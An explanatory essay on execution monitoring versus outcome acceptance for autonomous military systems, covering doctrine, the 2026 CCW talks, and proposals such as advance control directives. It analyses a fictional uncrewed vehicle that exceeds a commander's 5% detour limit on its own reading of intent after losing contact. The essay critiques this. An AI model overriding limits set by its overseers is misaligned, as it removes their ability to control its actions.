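# Whether military commanders monitor how autonomous systems carry out delegated plans

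## Delegated plans, monitoring and accountability

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each step. A commander is the person who has authority to order the system's use and is responsible for that order. When the system reports that it has met its objective, the commander may or may not know how it did so. Execution monitoring means following how the system acts during the mission, with enough information and time to step in. Outcome acceptance means treating the mission as properly done because the system met its objective, without examining the steps. Commanders face this choice with unarmed vehicles, drones that search for targets, and software that plans and acts on their behalf.

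### What makes a plan delegated

A delegated plan is a task that a commander gives to a system as a goal with limits, leaving the system to choose some or all of the steps. Remote piloting falls outside this definition because a person makes the choices throughout the flight. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, the US naval officer Tim McGeehan gives the examples of the ScanEagle and the MQ-8 Fire Scout, uncrewed aircraft with a constant data link to an operator. He contrasts them with a vehicle that solves problems along the way after the commander uploads a mission, and that may or may not report back. A missile sent to a fixed point also falls outside the definition. Nobody steers it after launch, but the firer has already set the destination and the guidance system only keeps the missile on course.

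Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, work through an invented case. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground with the highest risk of detection, a partly covered one off the road, and a steep, well-hidden one that is slow and drains the batteries. The commander picks the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The order also contains two reporting triggers, which are preset conditions under which the system must report or ask for a decision. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, and it must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the expected travel time.

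On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, adding 2 to 3% to its travel time. This is within its limits, so it adjusts and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for approval, but the message fails in a communications dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander receives the notice partway through and confirms the decision. Hepworth and colleagues describe the capability as fictional, so the story isn't evidence about existing machines. It does distinguish several things that the phrase "human control" tends to treat as one.

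### Four moments at which a person can take part

Before the mission starts, a person can set the goal and the advance limits, which are bounds on target, area, time or risk. In the evacuation, these are the destination, the chosen route, the priority on concealment and the 5% threshold.

On an armed mission, a person can also approve a target, which means deciding that the weapon may attack a particular object. Approval may come before launch or minutes before impact. The evacuation involves no target approval because the vehicle attacks nothing.

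A person can monitor the system as it carries out the plan. The evacuation commander does this in part, reading and answering periodic updates, but loses sight of the vehicle just when it exceeds its limits.

Finally, a person can review the mission afterwards from logs, video or an inspection of the damage. This differs from execution monitoring because the reviewer may learn everything about how the system acted but can no longer change it. It also differs from outcome acceptance, because the reviewer examines the method.

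An operator can approve a target without monitoring how the weapon attacks it. The U.S. Department of Defense relied on this distinction in its 2012 rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule still allowed an attack on a previously selected target, even though nobody could then see how the weapon carried it out. An operator can also monitor an entire flight without approving a particular target, when the system selects targets itself.

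A Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish from outside what people decided and monitored during an attack. The drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, human operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the target, apparently propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) adds that the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, from which Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it flew fully autonomously. The two accounts fit together most easily if the operators fixed the area before launch. In that case people set the goal, but nobody approved the object that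 the drone struck or could watch the strike. However, the evidence comes from wreckage, and much of the interpretation comes from one side in the war.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises the system's actions. According to Outlook India, these are not agreed legal classes, and how much control a person has depends on the system's design, its deployment and whether an operator can intervene before an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either, and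 that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised systems and the newer idea of "agentic warfare".

The most cited official definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that replaced the 2012 rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive as defining it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed so that operators can override them but which need no operator input to keep operating.

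"On the loop" therefore describes a person's ability to intervene, whether or not that person is watching. For example, two operators could sit at identical consoles, each with a working stop button. One has followed the mission from launch, knows why the vehicle turned north ten minutes ago, and is ready to halt it. The other is busy with a different screen and will learn of a wrong turn only once the vehicle has arrived. Both are on the loop, but only the first is monitoring execution. Much of the dispute over "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real and not nominal control over the use of force, concerns differences of this sort.

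One system can also occupy several positions at once. A drone that plans its own route and then waits for permission to fire has a human in the loop for the shot, and possibly out of the loop for everything before it. A system's position can change during a mission. Homeland Security News Wire relays a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces used ten drones that lost their communications link and then relied on onboard software to find and attack targets. The account rests on a Ukrainian drone developer. If it is right, no one could supervise the drones after they lost the link.

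### Command, control and mission command

Armed forces had terms for delegation long before they had autonomous systems. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) distinguishes command, which is deciding what must be done and leading people towards it, from control, which is monitoring and influencing the action. Execution monitoring is therefore part of control. But the Navy also holds that some control can be provided beforehand, through training, shared doctrine and a plan that makes clear what subordinates must accomplish and why. A commander may thus exercise control in the Navy's sense without watching the mission, so we cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone is monitoring it.

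The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) distinguishes command from control by the authority each involves. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates through rank or assignment. Control is authority over part of the activities of subordinate or other organisations, and it includes responsibility for implementing orders. Control works through direction, feedback, information and communication. How often feedback arrives depends on the operation, from a submarine that reports rarely to a landing under fire that needs constant contact.

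The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control Theory* lists supervising to ensure proper execution separately from monitoring results through feedback. An order to "monitor" a system could mean either. A commander who checks only whether the target is destroyed or the cargo has arrived is monitoring results.

Mission command is a style of command in which commanders tell subordinate commanders what to achieve and why, and the subordinates decide how (U.S. Air Force, *Mission Command*, 2023). The Australian Defence Force traces the idea to the Prussian Army's study of Napoleon's victories in 1805 and 1806, while the U.S. Air Force starts with the later Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke.

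It depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose, method and end state. In the Australian doctrine, the method is a brief account, no longer than a paragraph, of the main things the force as a whole must do. Subordinates still choose how to do them, and the account still holds when the detailed plan has failed. In the evacuation story, the intent is to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and the vehicle falls back on it when the link drops.

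The other end of the scale is what the Australians call prescriptive command and the US Navy calls detailed control. Commanders give explicit orders and expect strict compliance, with information flowing up and instructions flowing down. Both forces hold that no commander works purely at one end. The Australian example is Lieutenant General John Monash, who planned the capture of the French village of Hamel in 1918. He would have sent the tanks in first, but he deferred to his subordinates, who wanted the infantry to lead behind a rolling artillery barrage. But before the battle he went three levels down the chain of command to check that battalion commanders understood their roles, and once the fighting began he insisted on one plan and one set of orders.

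Commanders can let a subordinate choose the method and still monitor how the subordinate carries it out. The Australian Defence Force calls it a "fundamental error" to treat mission command as "set and forget", and requires commanders to verify both planning and execution. How often they check depends on the team's experience, the importance of the mission and how fast the situation is changing. Drawing on earlier research on command, Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting constraints and monitoring. The doctrine is written for human subordinates, but Hepworth and colleagues would extend it to machines under the name "meaningful human command", with delegation within the commander's intent replacing direct supervision.

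### Commander, operator and accountability

Often an operator, not the commander, directs or watches the system during the mission. The 2023 US directive replaced the term "human operator" with "operator", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person who operates the weapon or the platform that carries it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In its announcement of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense names commanders and operators separately, and places duties of care on the people who authorise, direct the use of, or operate a weapon. One person may do all of this, as the commander in the evacuation nearly does. In other cases, an operator may follow the whole mission while the commander hears only that it succeeded, so whether the commander monitored it depends on what the operator reported.

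Accountability means having to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Under Australian Defence Force doctrine, commanders answer for both the outcome and how it was achieved, regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault. The consequences range from removal from command to trial. The doctrine cites General Joseph Votel as a model. In 2017, as head of US Central Command, he told a Senate committee that he was responsible for a raid in Yemen that had killed an American serviceman and, by the military's estimate, between four and twelve civilians. He said he was responsible because he answered for whatever was done in his region.

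Commanders still carry this burden when they delegate. The U.S. Navy holds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility or accountability, and a writer for The Forge, an Australian defence website, rejects the idea that mission command moves responsibility onto the subordinate. The U.S. Air Force warns that if superiors punish commanders for things reasonably beyond their control, commanders will protect themselves by withholding authority from subordinates. This professional accountability is broader than command responsibility, which is the criminal liability of superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control.

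An accountability gap exists when someone should answer for a harm, but nobody can fairly or lawfully be held to account for it. Under execution monitoring, a gap can open when the person monitoring the system had a duty to step in but lacked the understanding or time to do so. Under outcome acceptance, a gap can open because nobody knew how the system was acting at the time, and the person who gave the order had neither chosen nor foreseen the action that caused the harm.

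## The case for supervising execution

The case for execution monitoring concerns the time between a commander's order and its effects, when the commander's knowledge of the situation goes steadily out of date. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Circumstances can change after launch.
2. The system may misread the change.
3. Only a person who is following events can notice the error and stop the system.
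4. A commander who delegates a plan must therefore put someone in a position to do so.

Humanitarian organisations and some former officers defend versions of this argument, mostly about weapons. They disagree about how much supervision it requires, and several ask for less than its conclusion might suggest.

### Why someone should be watching

*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an example of how a target's legal status can change after a weapon is launched. An army uses a civilian bus to move soldiers, which makes the bus a military target. If the bus returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes, the law protects it again. Cases like this are why the law requires some attacks to be called off after they have begun. The ICRC has a similar worry about people, since a combatant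 may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the weapon attacks. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A tank or a warship poses less of a problem because it is military by nature and will very likely still be a lawful target an hour later.

Autonomy adds to this uncertainty. With an autonomous weapon, the surroundings trigger the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the user therefore doesn't know or choose the exact target, time or place. A gunner firing at a fixed point has to worry about who may walk into it, but someone who sends a drone to search a valley has to worry about everything there that might resemble a target.

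Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, in part because they can't understand subtle clues to people's intentions. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes the same point from experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier uses context to infer which, while on Ramos's account a computer compares pixels with learned patterns.

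Ramos's own story supports the argument less than he allows. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. So a trained person with good information, present at the scene, made the kind of mistake that people hope human judgement will prevent. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He concludes that machines should inform the decision to fire but never make it. That supports human approval of targets, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone should watch what happens afterwards.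 The panicked radio call he remembers does bear on monitoring, since it could reach him only because people on the ground saw what the shooting was doing.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a person can notice an error and stop the system. A vehicle can detect that it has left its permitted area or lost its link, and halt without help, but only if its designers or commander anticipated the problem. A person who follows events may also recognise a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a funeral procession on a road that was empty at launch. The case for supervision is therefore strongest in unpredictable surroundings. Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but he rules them out for close combat on the ground against enemies who hide among civilians.

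The argument also covers unarmed systems. The commander in the evacuation story had approved a route based on conditions at departure, and the fallen tree changed those conditions while the vehicle was out of contact. The detour turned out well, but if it had led past an enemy post that the vehicle did not recognise, someone with a picture of the whole area might have called the vehicle back.

### What a supervisor needs

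A person watching a screen can't necessarily supervise the system, and supporters of "meaningful human control" want to ensure that they can. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes the phrase as a requirement that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, above all the choice and engagement of targets. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "sufficient". For someone supervising a mission under way, sufficient oversight depends on understanding, information, time and a working means of intervention.

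Understanding an autonomous system means knowing what it is likely to do in the current conditions and when it tends to fail. Commanders need to know the risks of the particular system, but they don't need to be able to write code, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, any more than they need to know the physics of bullets. The ICRC wanted states to require that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it regards realistic testing and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

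Information means current facts about the mission, in a form that a person can use. An operator who sees only a drone's position on a map won't know if the drone's software is uncertain whether it has found a radar or a water tank. Just Security warns that interfaces which hide uncertainty can make intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

An operator supervising an autonomous system needs enough time to notice a problem, work out what it means, decide what to do and act. If a drone picks a target four seconds before impact and the operator needs ten seconds to do all this, the operator cannot intervene in time.

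An operator might intervene by sending a stop command or a new instruction, or by destroying the weapon in flight. The method must work when the operator needs it. In the evacuation story, the commander had the authority to approve or refuse the detour, but the vehicle's message failed in a dead zone.

A supervisor who lacks any one of these can't make up for it with the others. Even all of them together don't guarantee that the supervisor will stay alert for hours.

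### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues tried to turn "human control" into practical measures. Their report was a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and it drew on a two-day expert workshop in June 2019. They sort the measures into controls on the weapon, on the environment and through human–machine interaction, and conclude that users need to combine all three.

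Controls on the weapon limit its targets, tasks and effects, as well as where and for how long it operates. They also include fail-safes and a way to deactivate the weapon. Controls on the environment affect the area where the weapon operates, for instance by keeping civilians out during the operation. Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

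Suppose a navy sends a drone to find and attack enemy radars within a set area of sea for forty minutes. The limits on area, time and target work without anyone watching, as does a fail-safe that ditches the drone if it malfunctions. Boulanin and colleagues count deactivation among the controls on the weapon, but unless it is automatic, somebody has to know when to do it. Keeping fishing boats out of the area also requires someone to watch, though that person watches the sea and may never look at the drone.

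So supervision itself falls under human–machine interaction, but parts of the other controls depend on it. This supports a more modest claim than the four-step argument does. Boulanin and colleagues read the law as requiring the user to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects and able to limit them. If a drone operates briefly in a small area of empty sea, the user might meet both requirements without anyone monitoring it. The user has to rely more on supervision when the area is larger, the mission is longer and more people are nearby.

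Just Security divides human control among developers, commanders and operators. Operators are the final safeguard because they guide the system, observe it in real time and end an engagement that may break the law. But Just Security also says that operators have the least control in some ways, and that a commander's limits on the mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention. On this view, supervision is still necessary, but developers and commanders exercise most of the control before it begins.

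### Refusing to delegate what nobody can supervise

A stronger position is that a commander should not delegate a plan if nobody can supervise it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, comes close to this. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on other systems. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

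The case for supervising execution rules out all unsupervised delegation only if control requires supervision. In that case, a commander may not send a drone beyond radio range to choose its own targets, however tight its limits. The commander may do so if good limits can provide control on their own.

The ICRC mostly proposes limits on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, ban those that target people, and restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. A commander can apply all of these rules before launch. They reduce the number of situations in which a supervisor would have to intervene, but they don't require anyone to monitor the weapon.

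JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, who call for systems that allow human intervention and require human input at specific steps in targeting. JURIST regards this as typical of the wider literature. But required input at specific steps is a form of approval, and a system that allows intervention may run for hours without anyone intervening.

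### How the UN talks changed the wording

Governments have argued over these distinctions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block wording that most others want. By 2019 the states' expert group had affirmed eleven guiding principles. These include that accountability cannot pass to machines and that armed forces must operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. The group also said it still had to clarify what type and degree of human involvement this meant.

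Campaigners and several states called for "meaningful human control". China also said in the talks that autonomous weapons must stay under such control. The United States consistently opposed the phrase, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, and also opposed the main alternative.

That alternative was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It appeared, as "control and judgement", in the November 2024 version of a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly during the talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that this version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without it. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary. Air defence at sea and a drone over a town could call for different arrangements, and a state could accept the phrase without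 accepting a fixed minimum of supervision.

The clause was still in the 18 December version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), but according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved it from the part on existing law to the duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move may have made it easier for a state to treat human control as something new that it had not yet agreed to.

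Human Rights Watch (2026) listed what human judgement and control involved in the draft that went to the final session, and urged states to keep it:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use is lawful and ethical;
- restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters;
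- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The rule on mission parameters matters most for delegated plans. Under it, a weapon could choose its route within the limits but could not extend its search area on its own, even if it found nothing.

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why the change mattered to some delegations. Israel said that people could easily read the old wording as ongoing human control over the system. It held that humans could exercise judgement through design, planning, limits and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Britain argued that human mechanisms were only one part of a wider set of controls, and that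 human judgement was the critical thing. Bangladesh feared that human involvement would become remote or merely procedural.

In the same debate, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC regarded the listed measures as a mandatory minimum. But it noted that two of them, apparently those on operational limits and deactivation, already contained the word "can". Users had to be able to do these things, but did not necessarily have to do them. Canada rejected even this minimum, and said that the measures depended on context and were not cumulative obligations.

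The chair made a similar change to the paragraph on understanding. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording called only for people to be able to understand the weapon.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. Losing the reference to explainability weakens the case for supervision in particular, because a person can't easily correct behaviour they don't understand.

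The drafting record suggests that the September text requires at most an ability to intervene, not monitoring. Even the ICRC, which wanted strong rules, read the draft measures that way. Shortly before adoption, Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. It added that a weapon could still act on its own within human-authorised parameters, including for navigation. One state's declaration can't settle what the others agreed to, and the text isn't binding.

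On a stricter reading of the text, a human who must be able to assess whether an attack is lawful needs new information as the facts change during the attack. An off switch gives little control over the attack's effects if nobody knows when to use it. But the governments that worked to keep continuous supervision out of the text are unlikely to accept this reading.

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By September, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, had backed negotiations on binding rules. Three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Russia had said at a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control (United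 Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The conference reached a compromise on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. It therefore created no duty to monitor an autonomous weapon or to be able to stop one, and left both questions to the next round of talks.

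### Whether supervision cancels the benefit of autonomy

Commanders delegate to machines partly because machines can act faster than people and carry on without a radio link. One objection to supervision is that these advantages are lost if a person must follow every step, leaving the commander with what is in effect an expensive remote-controlled vehicle. Singapore made this argument in the September debate, against a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. It took the proposal to mean constant human control, which it said contradicted the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no operator could intervene meaningfully.

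A person can supervise an autonomous system without steering it. Someone monitoring a supply vehicle on a two-hour journey can leave every turn to the vehicle and intervene once or not at all. This still saves the commander the work of driving, though it takes some of the supervisor's time.

Air defence needs a different answer, and the ICRC's is that users must control the weapon's effects. It says the measures it supports set no precise limit on area or duration and reflect how armed forces already use autonomous weapons. A ship's crew could switch the system on when an attack is likely, restrict it to incoming missiles and keep it off when airliners are near. This protects people, but mainly through limits set before the system fires. Supporters of supervision who accept this answer concede that nobody will monitor execution in the fastest engagements.

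Losing the radio link is a harder problem. If a weapon may proceed only while someone can supervise it, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. The ICRC doesn't demand direct control, but it counts the ability to deactivate a weapon among its minimum measures, and it is hard to see how a user could deactivate a drone that no longer receives messages. A timer or an automatic abort would help, but it would also end some missions that would have succeeded. Under such a rule, the ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly went on to attack after losing contact would have had to turn back or crash. That may give up a lot for little protection when the target is a column of tanks in open country, but it looks more reasonable over a city, as the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests.

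## The case for commanding by intent and advance limits

A company commander who sends a platoon over a ridge can't see what it does on the far side. The commander briefs the lieutenant, sets a boundary and a time to report, and still answers for what the platoon does. People who would leave execution to autonomous systems argue that if commanders may delegate to soldiers who are out of sight, they may delegate to a machine on similar terms, after carefully choosing the task, the limits and the machine.

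Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers themselves autonomous weapon systems, since they must use their own judgement once the fighting starts. Training cannot guarantee that a soldier will obey the law of war, but armed forces still send soldiers into battle because training and responsible command make lawful conduct likely enough. Corn would hold machines to the same standard and field one only after tests show that it complies with the law about as reliably as a soldier, or better. Miller, a US Army lawyer, makes the legal argument in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He points out that the law holds commanders responsible because they control an operation as a whole, and that they have never controlled each pull of the trigger.

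Constant supervision not only slows the machine down but also ties it to a radio link, which an enemy can jam, as happens routinely in Ukraine. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a system built around such a link gives the enemy more ways to attack it, whereas a machine that carries its orders and limits on board can keep working after the link fails. There may also be too few people to supervise every machine. Devitt (2023), in an earlier work also called *Meaningful Human Command*, cites the military writer Mick Ryan's description of a future task force in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robots. Some robots would act too fast for anyone to follow, and others, such as a vehicle crossing the deep ocean at a few knots, would act so slowly that nobody would stay attentive.

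Some mistakes are made before a weapon is released. In May 1999 a US aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners had used faulty maps and the review process missed the error. Watching the bomb fall would not have revealed the mistake, because it went exactly where the crew had sent it. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, uses the case to argue that people control a weapon most meaningfully when they decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions.

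### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues have worked out this position most fully. They think direct supervision suits simple machines and commanders who micromanage, and they would replace it with delegation within the commander's intent. They call their approach "outcomes-based rather than actions-based". In their view, people are in charge if the system delivers what the commander wanted within the limits the commander set, even if nobody could have corrected each action along the way.

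The phrase suggests less checking than they want. They expect the force to certify the machine's permitted range of behaviour. The machine reports as it goes, its decisions must remain observable and verifiable, and the commander is to "trust but verify". They also want two-way communication, because the commander needs to know before the machine sets off that it has understood the intent and what it plans to do.

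How far this works depends on how much of mission command a machine can take part in. In 2020 the researcher Robert Bunker assessed each principle. He thought machines could accept risk but could not share mutual trust, and he answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four "yes and no" answers to yes, with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. They rely partly on the evacuation story, in which the vehicle grasps the commander's intent, but this is weak evidence because they wrote the story. They also concede that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of a mission. Until somebody does, a commander can't easily tell whether a machine has understood an order or has only repeated it back.

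### The evacuation as a test

The story is still a useful test of the idea because something goes wrong in it. The arrangement works until the vehicle reaches the fallen tree. The force trained, evaluated and certified the software for such missions months before. The vehicle repeats its orders back before it leaves, and the commander agrees with its decision to slow down because of the dust.

At the tree, the vehicle sends a message reporting the 7% detour, a higher risk of mechanical trouble and the casualty's stable condition. When that message fails, the vehicle sends a second one saying it is going ahead at once to make up time. The commander approves late, accepting that the vehicle has exceeded its threshold for the sake of the mission. After delivering the soldier, the vehicle reviews its own performance.

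Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and a human driver who did the same would probably earn praise. But the commander hardly needed a firm limit while the link worked, because the vehicle could request a decision. Once the link failed, nobody could watch the vehicle and the limit was the only control left, yet the vehicle overrode it based on its own interpretation of the intent. The detour therefore depended entirely on the machine's judgement, which is what sceptics doubt.

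The order was partly to blame. It didn't specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer after reporting a detour of more than 5%, or what it should do if no message got through. Officers could read the 5% either as the point at which the vehicle had to report, which it tried to do, or as a limit, which it exceeded. The order also covered only departures from the route, not the total delay. If the 2 to 3% lost to the dust comes on top of the detour, the soldier reached surgery 9 to 10% late.

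The breach was also small. On an hour's journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is just over four. We don't learn what the vehicle would have done if the only way round had added 40%, or had led through a village where it might draw fire. The commander's approval also decided little, because the vehicle was already partway round and turning back would probably have taken longer than going on.

If the soldier had died on the detour, investigators would have asked why the vehicle passed a threshold that the commander had set, and the late approval would have looked like an excuse, even though the vehicle would have made the same choice on the same information. Hepworth and colleagues write that the episode reaffirms the vehicle's competence, but a good result can't show that by itself. Whether the detour was right depends on what the vehicle had detected when it reached the tree, and investigators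 could judge that only from a record.

### Deciding before the mission

One more sentence in the order would have removed the doubt: "If you can't reach me, accept a delay of up to 10%, and otherwise wait." Devitt proposes that commanders set out such instructions thoroughly. Her version of "meaningful human command", a phrase she used before Hepworth and colleagues took it up, centres on a document she calls an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide.

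An advance control directive governs what a system may do while nobody can intervene. Devitt lists nine kinds of content, including a description of the machine and the conditions it can handle, the types of mission the commander authorises, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the machine must record for later review. Her less controversial examples are rules for robots that look for trapped miners and for automatic defences against cyberattack. Unarmed systems also need directives, because a fleet of underwater vehicles might damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters.

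Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and would simulate events at a speed people can follow. A simulation can slow down a cyber defence so that a person can consider each decision, or compress a long undersea patrol into a session short enough to hold someone's attention. Monitoring would thus take place before and after the mission. The commander studies the system's behaviour in simulation beforehand and adjusts its limits. During the mission the system records its actions, and it supplies the record once communications return.

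The medical precedent is the advance care directive, which dates from the 1970s. Devitt cites a wealth of evidence that these directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine's commitments won't change. That may be enough for a patrol in an empty stretch of sea, but it helps less on a battlefield, where the surprises come from outside the machine. In one of her examples, an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded boat with civilians aboard and could help them only by revealing its position. If the directive doesn't cover such a case, the vessel may sail on.

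Devitt and Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase but disagree about what a system should do when the plan fails. Devitt expects directives to be more detailed than orders to people, with many branches authorised in advance, and the system can't act outside them. The vehicle in the story responds to the fallen tree by acting on what the commander would have wanted, whereas Devitt's could take the detour only if the directive allowed for it. Her approach is safer when the machine might misread the intent, but worse when the directive's writers have missed something. She recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

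### Limits on time and place

Miller asks for less than a full directive. He thinks meaningful human control should mean the control a commander needs to command responsibly, and he sets three conditions for a weapon's design. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and pass this on to their forces. They must be able to limit at least when and where it operates. They must also be able to investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

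Miller imagines a weapon that finds and destroys tanks. In tests, it mistakes other things for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander wants to use it along a main road that runs through towns. She can confine it to stretches far from the towns, run it when civilian traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep drivers out. Using the weapon this way frees her attack helicopters to support the infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from residents. If she wants the weapon closer to the towns, she can also mark places it must never fire on, such as hospitals and religious buildings. If the risk is still too high, Miller concludes that she needs more direct control, with a person either choosing the targets or supervising the weapon.

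He also fills the gap left by the evacuation order. Where an enemy may jam the link, the commander should be able to decide beforehand whether a supervised weapon keeps attacking or stops when it loses contact. It may keep attacking only if the law would have allowed her to use it there without supervision. If the weapon can't accept such an instruction and she can't protect it from jamming, she should plan as though nobody will be supervising it. This is a good rule because it stops a commander from relying on supervision that the enemy can cut off.

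The United States has made a similar argument at the UN. In March 2019 its delegate Karl Chang said that the term "meaningful human control" obscured the real challenges, and that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) quotes an example from a 2018 US working paper. If a weapon can attack only within the boundaries of an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a military objective, using the weapon there resembles shelling the complex with artillery, where nobody steers the shells after firing them either.

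The comparison works as long as everything inside the boundary is a lawful target, but it is less useful for a search across open country. The American position also depends on what counts as the commander's intention. In the Australian doctrine, intent includes the method as well as the end state, so a commander who knows only that a machine reached the end state can't tell whether it carried out the intent.

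Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, goes further and claims that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. This makes human control true by definition, and the same reasoning would put a human in the loop of a landmine.

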